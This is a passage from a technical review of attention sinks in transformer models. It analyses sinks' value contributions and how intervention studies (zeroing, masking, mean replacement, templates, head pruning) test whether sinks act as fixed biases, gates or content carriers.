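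The other two factors are also less specific to the sink than their names suggest. Their product, $\tilde v_i \cdot o_t / \|o_t\|^2$, contains the output, which depends on every other token. Within a text, a head's sink has a fixed value vector, so this product changes between positions only because the output does. The figure of 0.725 therefore partly reflects how much the dispersed part varies between positions, as well as how sinks differ between heads.

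### The constant in the dispersed part

Value vectors with positive cosines have a mean that isn't zero. If $\mu$ is the mean of the ordinary value vectors in a head and $r_i = v_i - \mu$ is what distinguishes token $i$, the dispersed part is

$$\sum_{i \notin C} p_{t,i}\, v_i = (1-\alpha_t)\,\mu + \sum_{i \notin C} p_{t,i}\, r_i$$

The first term, $(1-\alpha_t)\mu$, points in the same direction at every position, as a single sink's contribution does. It grows when the head attends less to the sink. If $\alpha_t$ is steady across positions, the head adds two constant vectors, $\alpha v_s$ and $(1-\alpha)\mu$, and the token split puts only $\alpha v_s$ in the concentrated part.

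The hidden constant from the dispersed tokens can be longer than the sink's contribution. With a cosine of 0.2 between ordinary tokens' value vectors, as in Llama 3.1 8B, their shared mean $\mu$ is about 0.45 times as long as a typical value vector. Suppose a typical value vector has length 1 and the sink's has length 0.2. At a concentrated weight of 0.9, the sink adds a vector of length 0.18 and the shared mean adds one of length 0.045. At a weight of 0.5, the sink adds 0.10 and the shared mean adds 0.22.

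But we don't know whether $\mu$ is the same in different texts. The published cosines compare tokens, and a mean taken within one text could reflect that text's topic. If so, $\mu$ would be constant only within that text.

The shared direction also explains why small attention weights don't average out. Suppose 100 ordinary tokens each get a weight of 0.001. Their updates add up to 0.1 × 0.45, or 0.045, along the shared direction. The parts that distinguish the tokens point in unrelated directions, so they add up to only about 0.009. A head that attends very weakly to everything thus adds mostly the shared mean, regardless of which tokens are at those positions.

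Cunningham and Muça Cirone call this semantic drift and propose that the sink cancels it. The negative cosines fit this proposal. A vector with a cosine of −0.2 with each of many tokens has a more negative cosine with their mean, because averaging removes what the tokens don't share. If the tokens have a mutual cosine of 0.2, the cosine with the mean is $-0.2/\sqrt{0.2}$, or −0.45. Mudarisov and colleagues similarly interpret their own cosines as a learned subtraction along the direction that a head's ordinary values share.

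The sizes fit less well. In the example with a sink of length 0.2 and a weight of 0.9, the drift is 0.045, but the sink subtracts 0.080 along the same direction, leaving a net −0.036. Exact cancellation needs a weight of 0.83, so any head whose weight varies will cancel too much at some positions and too little at others. The sink also adds 0.16 perpendicular to the drift, twice what it subtracts along the drift. According to Cunningham and Muça Cirone, this perpendicular component has a separate function, which is to keep the outputs of quiet heads from all pointing in the shared direction.

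They support this with a plot of head outputs and a cone that contains 90% of the ordinary value vectors. Short outputs lie outside the cone, but fall inside it when the sink's value is set to zero. The second result is almost guaranteed by geometry, because without the sink the output is a sum of ordinary value vectors with positive weights, and such a sum can't leave a cone that contains all of them. The plot confirms that the sink moves the outputs of quiet heads away from the shared direction, but it doesn't show that the model depends on this effect.

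Values share a component in other kinds of model too. *VC-Attention* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2026) examined four video-generating models to store their value vectors at lower precision. The mean value vector of 128 neighbouring tokens held about 17% of the vectors' squared length, which corresponds to an average cosine of 0.16 if the vectors are equally long. Grouping similar tokens instead of neighbours raised the mean's share to 48%, compared with 18% for random numbers grouped in the same way. So the values in these models form groups, each with its own mean. If language models are similar, the constant in the dispersed part would change when a head's attention shifts from one group of tokens to another.

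### When a head's output is shortest

If attending to its sink switches a head off, the head's output should be shortest when the sink takes all the weight. Cunningham and Muça Cirone show that it usually isn't. Let $a$ be the length of the sink's value vector, $\kappa$ the length of the weighted mean $u_t$ of the other values, and $\gamma$ the dot product of the two vectors. Squaring $o_t = \alpha v_s + (1-\alpha)u_t$ gives

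$$\|o_t\|^2 = \alpha^2 a^2 + 2\alpha(1-\alpha)\gamma + (1-\alpha)^2\kappa^2$$

This is exact at any single position. It becomes a model of the head if $\kappa$ and $\gamma$ are the same at all positions, so that only $\alpha$ varies. Cunningham and Muça Cirone tested this in Llama 3.1 8B by fitting the dispersed part's length, and its dot product with the sink, as multiples of $1-\alpha$. The median $R^2$ was above 0.7 in most layers. Part of that fit is guaranteed, because the dispersed part contains the factor $1-\alpha$ and so must be zero when all the attention weight is on the sink.

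To find the weight at which the output is shortest, set the derivative with respect to $\alpha$ to zero:

$$2\alpha a^2 + 2(1-2\alpha)\gamma - 2(1-\alpha)\kappa^2 = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \alpha^* = \frac{\kappa^2-\gamma}{a^2+\kappa^2-2\gamma}$$

With $a = 0.2$, $\kappa = 1$ and a cosine of −0.2, $\gamma$ is −0.04 and $\alpha^*$ is about 0.93. The output then has length 0.185, and it lengthens slightly to 0.200 as the sink takes the rest of the weight. Nearly all of the shortening from 1 to 0.185 comes from moving weight onto a short vector.

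The effect is larger if the remaining weight is spread over many tokens. Cunningham and Muça Cirone define $\kappa$ in two ways. In the main text it is the average length of the ordinary value vectors, while in the derivation it is the length of their weighted mean. Only the second makes the formula exact, and it can be much smaller. For many tokens with a mutual cosine of 0.2, $\kappa$ is 0.45 instead of 1, while $\gamma$ stays at −0.04. The minimum then moves to $\alpha^* = 0.75$, with a length of 0.141:

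| Weight on the sink | Output length, $\kappa = 1$ | Sink's contribution weight, $\kappa = 1$ | Output length, $\kappa = 0.45$ | Sink's contribution weight, $\kappa = 0.45$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.490 | 0.00 | 0.200 | 0.00 |
| 0.70 | 0.305 | 0.12 | 0.144 | 0.54 |
| 0.75 | 0.265 | 0.21 | 0.141 | 0.75 |
| 0.90 | 0.188 | 0.82 | 0.165 | 1.06 |
| 0.93 | 0.185 | 0.93 | 0.174 | 1.05 |
| 1.00 | 0.200 | 1.00 | 0.200 | 1.00 |

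The contribution weights in this table are for the head's own output. In each column they depend only on the attention weight, rising from zero to about one as it goes from 0.5 to 1. But the rise isn't linear, and lines through the origin, like those in the regression, fit it badly. This is another reason a low $R^2$ for attention weight doesn't mean the sink's contribution is independent of attention weight.

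Cunningham and Muça Cirone attribute the minimum below 1 to the sink's opposition to the other tokens. Opposition deepens the minimum but isn't required. From the formula, $\alpha^*$ is below 1 whenever $\gamma$ is less than $a^2$, or equivalently whenever the cosine between the sink and the mean of the others is less than $a/\kappa$. (They state this condition correctly in their derivation.) With $a = 0.2$ and $\kappa = 1$:

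| Cosine between sink and mean | $\alpha^*$ | Shortest output |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.93 | 0.185 |
| 0 | 0.96 | 0.196 |
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.199 |
| 0.2 or more | 1 | 0.200 |

Changing $\alpha$ moves the output along the straight line between $u_t$ and $v_s$, and the point nearest to zero usually lies before the end at $\alpha = 1$. Even when the sink points slightly towards the other tokens, the output is shorter if those tokens keep a little of the weight. A minimum at $\alpha$ below 1 is therefore weak evidence that a model uses its sink to oppose other tokens, and the negative cosines are better evidence.

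### Image tokens as sinks

*Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* also measures how much image sinks add to the output in ten vision-language models, using questions about small objects in large photographs. An image token counts as a sink if it gets at least 100 times the average attention within the image and isn't part of the object in question. The study divides the length of these tokens' summed value updates by the length of the head's output, in the layer where image sinks are strongest. Seven models had strong image sinks:

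| Model | Image sinks' share of attention within the image | Image sinks' length relative to output | Text sink's length relative to output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.70 | 0.11 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.52 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.29 | 0.03 | 0.38 |
| Pixtral-12B | 0.77 | 0.16 | 0.49 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.62 | 1.20 | 0.00 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 0.80 | 1.07 | 0.00 |

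The range of 0.03 to 0.16 applies only to image sinks in the first four models. The text sink, usually the first token, contributes 0.38 to 0.66 of the output's length. In these four models, the image sinks' value vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.7 to 0.8 with the text sink's, so the two contributions largely reinforce each other. If the concentrated set included both, the concentrated part would be substantial.

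The text sink's figures aren't comparable with the much smaller 0.14 for the first token in Llama 3.1 8B. The text sink's figures are lengths relative to the output of a single head in one layer, and they stay positive even when the contribution opposes the output. The 0.14 is a signed projection onto the output of the whole layer, averaged over all layers. Relative lengths also don't sum to 1. In Gemma-4-12B, the image sinks' contribution is 1.2 times as long as the full output, which is possible because the other tokens cancel part of it.

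Image sinks add so little in the first four models partly because their value vectors are short and partly because the image as a whole gets only a modest share of the total attention. The table gives the sinks' share of the attention within the image. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the text sink takes 74% of the question's attention, so the image sinks can get at most about 18%. In an example from *VisiPruner* (2025), the image sinks receive about 5% of the attention. That study also found that their value vectors are much shorter than those of other image tokens.

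In Gemma-4's sliding-window layers, the image gets 51% to 60% of the question's attention, so the image sinks of Gemma-4-12B get roughly 37% of the total. That is about twice the upper limit for Qwen3-VL-8B, but the sinks' contribution is eleven times as long relative to the output. The difference in attention is too small to explain this, so most of the gap must come from the length of the sinks' value vectors, which is ordinary in Gemma-4 but less than a tenth of the median image token's in the other four models.

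## What happens when the contribution is removed or replaced by a constant?

If a sink's contribution works as a bias, a model should get worse without it and stay the same when a constant takes its place. There are several ways to remove a contribution, however, and they test different things. Take a head with one sink, whose output at position $t$ is

$$o_t = \alpha_t v_s + (1-\alpha_t)\,u_t$$

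Setting the sink's value vector to zero leaves $(1-\alpha_t)u_t$, so every other token adds exactly what it added before. Masking the sink sets its attention weight to zero and rescales the other weights to sum to 1. This leaves $u_t$, which is ten times as long as $(1-\alpha_t)u_t$ when $\alpha_t$ is 0.9. If a model breaks down after masking, the cause may therefore be the larger contribution from ordinary tokens rather than the loss of the sink's value vector.

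The remaining interventions keep the attention weights and put another vector $v'$ in place of the sink's value, which changes the output by

$$\alpha_t\,(v' - v_s)$$

Mean replacement sets $v'$ to the average of the sink's value over many inputs, which tests whether variation in that value matters. Donor replacement sets $v'$ to the sink's value from one other input, which tests whether the head passes on something specific to the original input. Setting $v'$ to an ordinary token's value shows what happens when real content receives a sink's attention weight.

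The table applies these to the head from the earlier worked example at position 5, where $\alpha_t$ is 0.9, $v_s$ is (−0.4, 0.6) and $u_t$ is (2, 1). The average sink value is assumed to be (−0.38, 0.58), and the ordinary value is (1, 3).

| Intervention | Output | Length of the change |
|---|---|---|
| None | (−0.16, 0.64) | 0 |
| Zero the sink's value | (0.20, 0.10) | 0.65 |
| Mask the sink and rescale | (2.00, 1.00) | 2.19 |
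| Use the average sink value | (−0.14, 0.62) | 0.03 |
| Use an ordinary value | (1.10, 2.80) | 2.50 |

Replacing the value vector $v_s$ tests only part of the bias claim, because the attention weight $\alpha_t$ still varies. A head whose sink value never changed would pass both mean and donor replacement, even if its attention to the sink varied widely. A full test would replace the product $\alpha_t v_s$ with its average over positions and texts, which none of the studies below did.

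Mean or donor replacement also changes nothing if every text opens with the same start marker, because the first token's value vector is then identical in every text.

### Zeroing the sink's value in language models

Two studies seem to disagree about zeroing. Cunningham and Muça Cirone multiplied the first token's value in Llama 3.1 8B by a factor between 0 and 1, in layers 2 to 30, where this model has sinks. On 128 web texts of 1,024 tokens, perplexity rose steadily as the factor fell. They concluded that the sink plays an active part in the computation. Fu and colleagues set the first token's value to zero in two Qwen3 models and described the loss as negligible. In a second version, they did this only in heads whose average attention weight on the first token exceeds 0.75. The table gives some of their scores, in per cent:

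| Model | Test | Unchanged | Zero in all heads | Zero in strong-sink heads only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Average of nine tests | 70.36 | 64.10 | 70.38 |
| Qwen3-8B | MMLU (exam questions) | 75.42 | 50.27 | 75.46 |
| Qwen3-8B | HellaSwag (choosing a continuation) | 74.97 | 61.02 | 76.32 |
| Qwen3-8B | BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 86.73 | 76.48 | 86.89 |
| Qwen3-8B | GSM8K (school mathematics) | 87.64 | 87.57 | 87.87 |
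| Qwen3-14B | Average of nine tests | 66.91 | 65.90 | 67.09 |
| Qwen3-14B | MMLU | 79.05 | 74.67 | 79.05 |

"Negligible" fairly describes the 14B average but not the 8B results. Guessing on MMLU gives about 25%, so Qwen3-8B lost half of its advantage over guessing. Both studies therefore show that zeroing the value in all heads can harm performance.

The last column shows no loss of accuracy when the first token's value is removed only from heads that give that token most of their weight. Most of the damage must then come from removing it in heads that attend to the token less, or from removing it in both groups at once. Qwen3 models have no fixed start marker, so the first token is part of the prompt, and some of the lower-weight heads may use its content. Fu and colleagues didn't zero the value in those heads alone, which would have settled whether they cause the damage by themselves.

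This result is some evidence against the bias interpretation. The heads with the strongest sinks are the most likely place to find a constant contribution, and these two models seem able to do without it there. But the test was mild. Fu and colleagues zeroed the value only after the model had stored its keys and values, so the model presumably processed the prompt with the value in place, whereas Cunningham and Muça Cirone changed it at every position. Accuracy is also less sensitive than perplexity, since it changes only when the model's preferred answer changes, while perplexity responds to every shift in probability. Measuring perplexity after zeroing only the strong-sink heads would make the two studies comparable.

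Cunningham and Muça Cirone attribute the rise in perplexity to the sink no longer opposing other tokens. Their experiment can't rule out other explanations, because scaling the value down shrinks the whole vector, including the part perpendicular to the direction the other tokens share. One could test their explanation by reversing only the opposing component and keeping the vector's length the same.

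Their experiment on the importance of words had a harsher result. They ranked tokens by various measures and set the values of the highest- or lowest-ranked ones to zero in every layer. When sinks could be among the removed tokens, removing the tokens with the most attention made the models collapse immediately. However, this removes other heavily attended tokens along with the sink. Zeroing in the first layers may also have a special effect. The first token's attention output is just its own value, and without it the token might never develop massive activations. The model would then lose both the sink and its contribution. Zeroing values only in layers after the massive activations appear would avoid this.

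Removing the lowest-ranked tokens damaged one model, Qwen3-8B, early on. Cunningham and Muça Cirone explain that this model relies on several sinks, some of which most of the measures rank as unimportant. If so, a model can need a contribution even when it is small. The harmless zeroing in the same model is consistent with this, because it affected only the first token and only some heads.

### Precomputed keys and values

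The quantization method of Chen and colleagues replaces sink tokens with constants. They ran each model on 64 texts of up to 512 tokens and made templates by averaging the sink tokens' keys and values in every layer after massive activations appear. When the model reads a new text, the method finds the sink tokens by their massive activations and sets them to zero before the activations can enter the residual stream. In the following layers, it inserts the templates wherever other tokens would attend to the sinks. Near the end of the network, it restores the sink tokens' hidden states from another template.

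Results without any reduction in precision show what the replacement does by itself:

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 60.99% | 60.91% | 7.81 | 7.82 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 62.44% | 62.44% | 5.47 | 5.48 |
| LLaMA2-70B | 68.95% | 68.84% | 3.32 | 3.33 |
| Mistral-7B | 66.89% | 65.84% | 5.32 | 5.35 |

Accuracy is the average over eight tests of common-sense reasoning, and perplexity is on WikiText in windows of 2,048 tokens.

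This is a much stronger test than the original mean replacement in LLaMA2, which fixed only two entries of each affected hidden state. It holds the sink's entire key and value constant in every head and removes the sink's hidden state from most of the network. The part of the sinks' contribution that these models depend on in the middle layers is therefore almost the same in every text.

Even the small rise in perplexity, from 5.47 to 5.48, may instead come from bad predictions after one or two sink tokens. Restoring a sink token from a template near the end makes the model predict much the same thing after that token in every text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so the rise adds about 4 units of loss over a window of 2,048 tokens, and those bad predictions could account for all of it.

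Mistral-7B lost about one percentage point of accuracy, more than the Llama models did. One possible reason, though only a guess, is that its three bias vectors differ from one another, so using a single average, or a template matched to the wrong token, would do more harm. Chen and colleagues treat all four results as preserving the model's performance.

The template results show that a constant is enough, but not that the constant must have a particular length. If the sink's value vector didn't matter, a zero vector would work equally well. Chen and colleagues inserted the key and value together, so their results can't distinguish a model that uses the sink's value from one that uses the sink only to absorb attention. Inserting the template key with a zero value vector would distinguish the two.

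### Removing massive activations from more models

Owen and colleagues repeated the zero and mean interventions on massive activations in a much wider range of models. They tested 18 models with and without a start marker, and found massive activations in 17 when the marker was present. As in the original experiment, zeroing changes the sink's key as well as its value, so its effect may resemble that of masking.

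The effect on perplexity varied enormously. These are some of the WikiText results with the start marker:

| Model | Original | Massive activations set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26,200,000 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 6.88 | 172 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 110 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 102 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 |
| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 5.28 |
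| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 |

Six of the 17 models collapsed completely, and perplexity rose at least tenfold in three others. In the remaining eight, it rose by no more than about 11%. Size and family don't explain the pattern, since Gemma-3-4B broke down while the smaller and larger Gemma-3 models did not. So the claim that massive activations are indispensable holds for LLaMA2 and several other models, but not in general.

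Owen and colleagues found no clear rule for which models survive. They noticed a weak tendency for models to break down if their massive activations appear abruptly, stay level and then vanish abruptly. In Falcon-2-11B, by contrast, they grow in several steps, and removing them does little. (Gemma-7B is an exception, since it collapses without following the abrupt pattern.)

The tendency may come more from the intervention than from the models. Owen and colleagues set the massive activations to zero only once, where they first appear. In LLaMA2-7B, a single early block writes nearly the whole value, so nothing later replaces it. If several blocks contribute, zeroing the first contribution leaves the later ones in place, and the model may recover its massive activations a few layers later. Zeroing would then be harmless because the activations came back. One could check this by measuring the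 activations in later layers or by zeroing them after every layer.

Replacing massive activations with their means hardly changed perplexity in any model. Much of this is guaranteed, however, because a start marker has the same massive activations in every text. The result is informative only for massive activations on later tokens, such as the first full stop in LLaMA2-7B, and for the runs without a start marker.

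### Null sinks and broadcast sinks

Zeroing a sink's contribution might harm some heads and not others because sinks have different effects. Fesser and colleagues distinguish null sinks from broadcast sinks. A null sink has a value vector close to zero, so attending to it adds almost nothing to the head's output. A broadcast sink has a value vector of ordinary length, so a head that attends to it adds nearly the same substantial vector at every position, and only this kind of sink can supply a substantial bias.

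The attention pattern looks the same in both cases, so Fesser and colleagues use two diagnostics. The first is the length of the sink's value relative to the other values in the head. They prove that a strong sink can't produce a near-zero output unless its own value is short. If the sink receives a weight of at least $1-\varepsilon$, the output is no longer than $\delta$, and the longest value vector in the head has length $V$, then

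$$\|v_s\| \le \frac{\delta + \varepsilon V}{1-\varepsilon}$$

This is because the other tokens have too little weight left to cancel a long sink vector. With $V = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and a sink weight of at least 0.95, the sink's value can't be longer than about 0.11. With a sink weight of 0.5, the limit is 1.1, which rules out nothing.

The second diagnostic is the rank of the attention update, which they measure as the stable rank. If the matrix $U$ of updates has singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$, its stable rank is

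$$\mathrm{sr}(U) = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2}$$

The stable rank of the updates is 1 if they are all multiples of one vector, and 4 if they spread equally over four perpendicular directions. Singular values of 10, 1, 1 and 1 give a stable rank of 1.03. A stable rank near 1 together with a value vector of ordinary length indicates a broadcast sink. The stable rank isn't enough by itself, because ordinary value vectors can also share a direction, and a head that spreads its attention over many of them may produce an update of low rank.

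### Two tasks with known answers

Fesser and colleagues tested the distinction on small transformers trained for tasks where they knew what the sink had to do. In the null task, a one-head model receives 32 tokens, each a random vector of 64 numbers. It must leave some tokens unchanged, which requires attention to add nothing, and turn the others into zero, which requires attention to add something. The token at position 0 is the same in every input and doesn't count towards the training loss, so the model can use it as a sink.

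The model learned to put 99.3% of the attention weight on position 0 for tokens that had to stay unchanged, compared with 1.2% for other tokens. After the output projection, the value at position 0 had a length of 0.063, compared with 7.872 for ordinary values. In a related version of the task, the attention sink formed fastest when about half the tokens required no update, but it also formed when that share was as low as a tenth or as high as nine tenths.

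The broadcast task is the one described earlier, in which a two-layer model adds a rotated copy of one selected token to every position. Both layers learned to attend strongly to the selected token, with average weights of 93% and 97%. The table shows the mean squared error on each task after each intervention, with the two layers of the broadcast model tested separately:

| Intervention | Null task | Broadcast task, layer 1 | Broadcast task, layer 2 |
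|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.019 | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| Zero the sink's value | 0.019 | 4.365 | 3.073 |
| Use the sink's value from another input | 0.019 | 0.102 | 1.949 |
| Use an ordinary value from another input | 0.500 | 0.255 | 2.013 |
| Mask the sink and rescale | 0.144 | 0.589 | 2.269 |

In the null task, removing the sink's value does not raise the error, but masking the sink raises it almost eightfold because ordinary values are then added to tokens that should stay unchanged. Replacing the sink's value with an ordinary one raises the error even more, and nearly all of the increase is at the positions that attend to the sink. The donor result is trivial here because position 0 holds the same token in every input.

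In layer 2 of the broadcast model, the sink carries the selected token's content, not just any large vector. After donor replacement, the output is wrong for its own input but right for the donor's, and the error relative to the donor's target falls from 1.914 to 0.230. An ordinary value from the donor changes the output by about as much, but the error relative to the donor's target rises to 2.123.

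Layer 1 is the closest of the three to an implicit bias. Zeroing its sink value does more damage than any other intervention in the table, but replacing it with a value from another input works almost as well as keeping the right one. Fesser and colleagues conclude that this layer matters but doesn't directly carry the content that the task requires. Using an ordinary token's value also works fairly well, as does masking the sink, which leaves the average of the ordinary values. More specifically, then, the second layer may depend on a component that nearly all of layer 1's value vectors share. This component would add the same constant to the output whichever token supplied it, like the shared mean in the dispersed part.

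### The same interventions in trained vision models

Sinks of both types occur in DINOv2-G, a large image model trained without labels. Fesser and colleagues found one cluster in the early and middle layers, with values less than a fifth as long as the others in the same head. A second cluster, in deeper layers, has values of ordinary length and updates with a stable rank of about 1. In early layers the sink token is usually the classification token, an extra token that collects information about the whole image, and in later layers it is usually an image patch.

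They then intervened on individual sinks and measured how much the patches' hidden states changed in the final layer, with the zeroing of a non-sink value as a control:

| Intervention | Null sinks | Broadcast sinks |
|---|---|---|
| Zero the sink's value | Little change | Large change |
| Use the head's average sink value | Little change | Much smaller change than with an ordinary value |
| Use the sink's value from another image | Little change | Much smaller change than with an ordinary value |
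| Use an ordinary value | Large change | Large change |
| Remove attention to the sink | Large change | Large change |

The broadcast column is the best direct evidence for an implicit bias in a trained model. These sinks add a vector that affects the final representation, but the vector from another image works nearly as well. The architecture can guarantee this in a language model with a start marker, but not in an image transformer. Image transformers have no causal mask, so every sink can take in information from the whole image, and its value could differ completely between images. Fesser and colleagues conclude that the contribution is largely the same across images in the heads they tested.

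"Largely" matters because the replacement still causes some change. They also measured hidden states instead of accuracy, and a small change in a hidden state may or may not affect what the model can do. The replacement value is still multiplied by the original attention weights, so the strength of the contribution could vary from patch to patch.

The two diagnostics can't distinguish these sinks from the one that carried content in the broadcast task, because both kinds have values of ordinary length and low-rank updates. Only replacing the value with one from another input distinguishes them.

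Chen and colleagues' templates also work in vision models, where the templates replace all detected sinks at once. The researchers measured accuracy on 1,000 images from ImageNet, a standard image classification dataset. At full precision, accuracy changed from 86.2% to 87.7% in DINOv2 ViT-L, from 84.7% to 84.5% in the smaller ViT-B, and from 73.0% to 71.5% in CLIP ViT-L, a model that matches images with text. The results show no consistent loss, since the changes go in both directions and a difference of 1.5 points is only 15 images.

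### Fixed registers

Some vision models have registers, extra tokens that belong to no part of the image and that training can use freely. The researchers who introduced them suggested that they gather information about the whole image. Sun and colleagues proposed instead that registers act as fixed biases. When they set the registers to their average values, classification accuracy on ImageNet hardly changed, so the models don't seem to need image-specific information from the registers, at least for this task. Classification requires only one label per image, though, and registers that vary between images might help with a task that depends on fine detail.

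Registers can also be sinks of either type. In DINOv2-G with four registers, Fesser and colleagues found that the registers take over most of the attention that would otherwise go to patches and the classification token. Most of these sinks have short value vectors and look null, while a smaller group has value vectors of ordinary length and updates of rank about 1. Replacing a null sink's contribution with its mean would be harmless whether or not its values are constant, because they add so little. Sun and colleagues' result therefore supports a bias only for the smaller group. Zeroing the registers' values head by head would show how much the model depends on that bias.

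## Is the contribution fixed, or does it change with the query and the text?

Replacing a sink's value vector with a constant does little harm in several models, but this does not show how steady the sink's attention weight is. Researchers' three explanations for sinks make different predictions about the weight $\alpha_t$ and the value $v_s$.

On the fixed-bias reading, from Sun and colleagues' work on massive activations, the sink adds the same vector everywhere. On the switch reading, the sink harmlessly absorbs attention that a head doesn't need, and the head strengthens or weakens its effect by moving attention off the sink or onto it. On the carrier reading, the sink's value marks the tokens that attend to it, and later layers use the mark.

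| Reading | Concentrated weight | Sink's value vector | What later blocks receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed bias | Steady | Not negligible, same in every text | A constant |
| Switch | Varies with the query | Near zero | More or less of the other tokens' content |
| Carrier | Differs between groups of tokens | Not negligible, may differ between sinks or texts | A mark showing which sink a token attended to |

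The survey by Su and colleagues lists the no-op theory and implicit bias as separate interpretations, but the labels overlap. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* concludes that the first token acts as a bias through its key. The key is short, but it makes a small angle with the queries, so it scores high with most queries. This claim is about the attention weight. The paper agrees with the switch reading about the value vector, which it treats as too short to matter.

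### The sink as a gate

Fu and colleagues give the switch reading its most precise form. They rescale the weights on the ordinary tokens so that these weights sum to 1:

$$\tilde p_{t,i} = \frac{p_{t,i}}{1-\alpha_t} = \frac{e^{s_{t,i}}}{\sum_{j \le t,\; j \ne s} e^{s_{t,j}}}$$

The second equality holds because $1-\alpha_t$ is the ordinary tokens' share of the softmax denominator. The rescaled weights are therefore exactly those that the head would have without a sink. If the sink's value is close to zero, the output becomes

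$$o_t \approx G_t \sum_{i \ne s} \tilde p_{t,i}\, v_i, \qquad G_t = 1-\alpha_t$$

The sink controls how much of the ordinary tokens' combined output the head passes on, but doesn't change those tokens' weights relative to each other. The gate $G_t$ is a sigmoid function of $L_t - s_{t,s}$, the pooled score of the ordinary tokens minus the sink's score. If the sink scores 4 and ten ordinary tokens score 0, the gate is 0.15. If one of the ten scores 6 instead, the gate rises to 0.88. The head therefore passes on most of this output when a token matches the query well, and little otherwise. The explicit gate in Qwen3-Next depends only on the current token's hidden state, whereas this implicit gate also depends on the keys of earlier tokens.

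The approximation is least accurate when the gate is nearly shut, since the sink can then supply much of the head's short output.

Fu and colleagues compare heads to the experts in a mixture-of-experts model, where a router sets how much each expert contributes. They score each head by its average gate over many tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, some heads scored high and many scored low. In a 2-billion-parameter model they trained, the pattern was nearly the same on different datasets. They call this head collapse. This finding partly contradicts the idea of a switch that responds to the text, because a gate that stays nearly shut on every dataset gives a steady $\alpha_t$, as the fixed-bias reading predicts. But an average over tokens can hide large changes between positions.

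Training can make heads more responsive to the input. Fu and colleagues added a loss term that penalizes uneven use of the heads. The pattern of head use then varied more between datasets, and the model's average accuracy over ten tests rose from 45.5% to 46.8%.

They also acknowledge that a head can have several sinks. The gate is then 1 minus the total weight on all the sinks, which in LLaMA2-7B would include the first full stop. However, punctuation often collects content from the text before it, so its value vector may not be negligible. They therefore suggest looking for tokens with both a large attention weight and a short value vector.

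### Active and dormant heads

*Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (Guo, Pai and colleagues, 2024) describes heads that switch between two phases. A head is dormant when it gives most of its attention weight to the sink and adds very little to the hidden state, and active when it gives its weight to relevant tokens and adds a lot.

Guo and colleagues first trained a one-layer, one-head transformer on sequences of characters. Most characters followed the letter-pair statistics of Shakespeare, but the character after a trigger ("t", "e" or the space) was a copy of the one before the trigger. The head learned to attend to the start marker at ordinary characters and to the preceding character at triggers. When they set the attention output to zero, predictions after triggers became worse than guessing, but the other predictions didn't change.

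They explain the short sink value as the result of a feedback loop. Softmax moves weight towards tokens with short values, and the attention those tokens receive shortens their values further. In a simplified version of the model, they derived what the sink's value should be at ordinary characters. If the sink has score $z$ and every other character scores 0, the loss is lowest when the value's entry for character $k$ is

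$$\beta_k = c - e^{-z} M_k\, \xi_k$$

Here $M_k$ is the number of times character $k$ occurs, $\xi_k$ is the length of its value vector, and $c$ is any constant. Putting this into the attention sum gives, with $M$ for the total number of characters,

$$\frac{e^{z}\beta_k + M_k\,\xi_k}{e^{z}+M} = \frac{c\,e^{z}}{e^{z}+M}$$

The right-hand side is the same for every $k$, and raising the scores of all characters equally doesn't change the prediction. The sink's value is nonzero because it cancels the other characters' contribution. A stronger sink needs a shorter value because the other characters contribute less. If $c$ is 0 and $M_k \xi_k$ is 6, the entry has to be −0.11 when the sink's score is 4, but only −0.002 when it is 8.

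This resembles the cancellation that Cunningham and Muça Cirone propose for Llama models, and it shows a good switch may need a small sink value that opposes the other tokens. But the derivation assumes character counts are the same at all positions. A start marker has the same value in every text, so in real texts it could cancel only the average leak.

Guo and colleagues also found a head in LLaMA2-7B (head 25 of layer 16, counting from 0) that is dormant on Wikipedia text and active on code from GitHub. Setting its output to zero made the model much worse at predicting code but had little effect on Wikipedia text. This head can't be adding the same constant to every text, because its concentrated weight depends on the kind of text. The Wikipedia result suggests the head's concentrated part isn't needed on Wikipedia text, since a dormant head adds little else. But LLaMA2-7B has 1,024 heads,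 so the loss of one small vector would be easy to miss.

Another of their experiments suggests a steadier weight. They separately appended each of 128 random tokens to the two-sentence prompt about summer and winter and recorded the attention scores in layer 24 of OLMo-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Each sink's score was nearly the same for every appended token, while the scores for other tokens varied much more. But $\alpha_t$ also depends on those other scores, and the experiment tested only one position in one short text.

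### Removing heads with strong sinks

If dormant heads add almost nothing, a model should work without them. In *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) removed heads one at a time from Gemma-3-4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-4B. Removing a head with a strong first-token sink hardly changed accuracy on MMLU. Sok and colleagues describe such heads as dumping grounds for surplus attention and suggest that they add nearly the same thing everywhere.

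Removing many of these heads together did more harm. At a pruning ratio of 25%, the average accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on eight tests fell from 67.3% to 63.1%, and its WikiText perplexity rose from 7.71 to 20.55. Many small constants may add up to one that the model depends on, or each head may be active at a few positions, so that removing many heads removes a lot of content. Replacing each removed output with its average would help distinguish these explanations, because it would repair the damage only if the damage came from losing constants.

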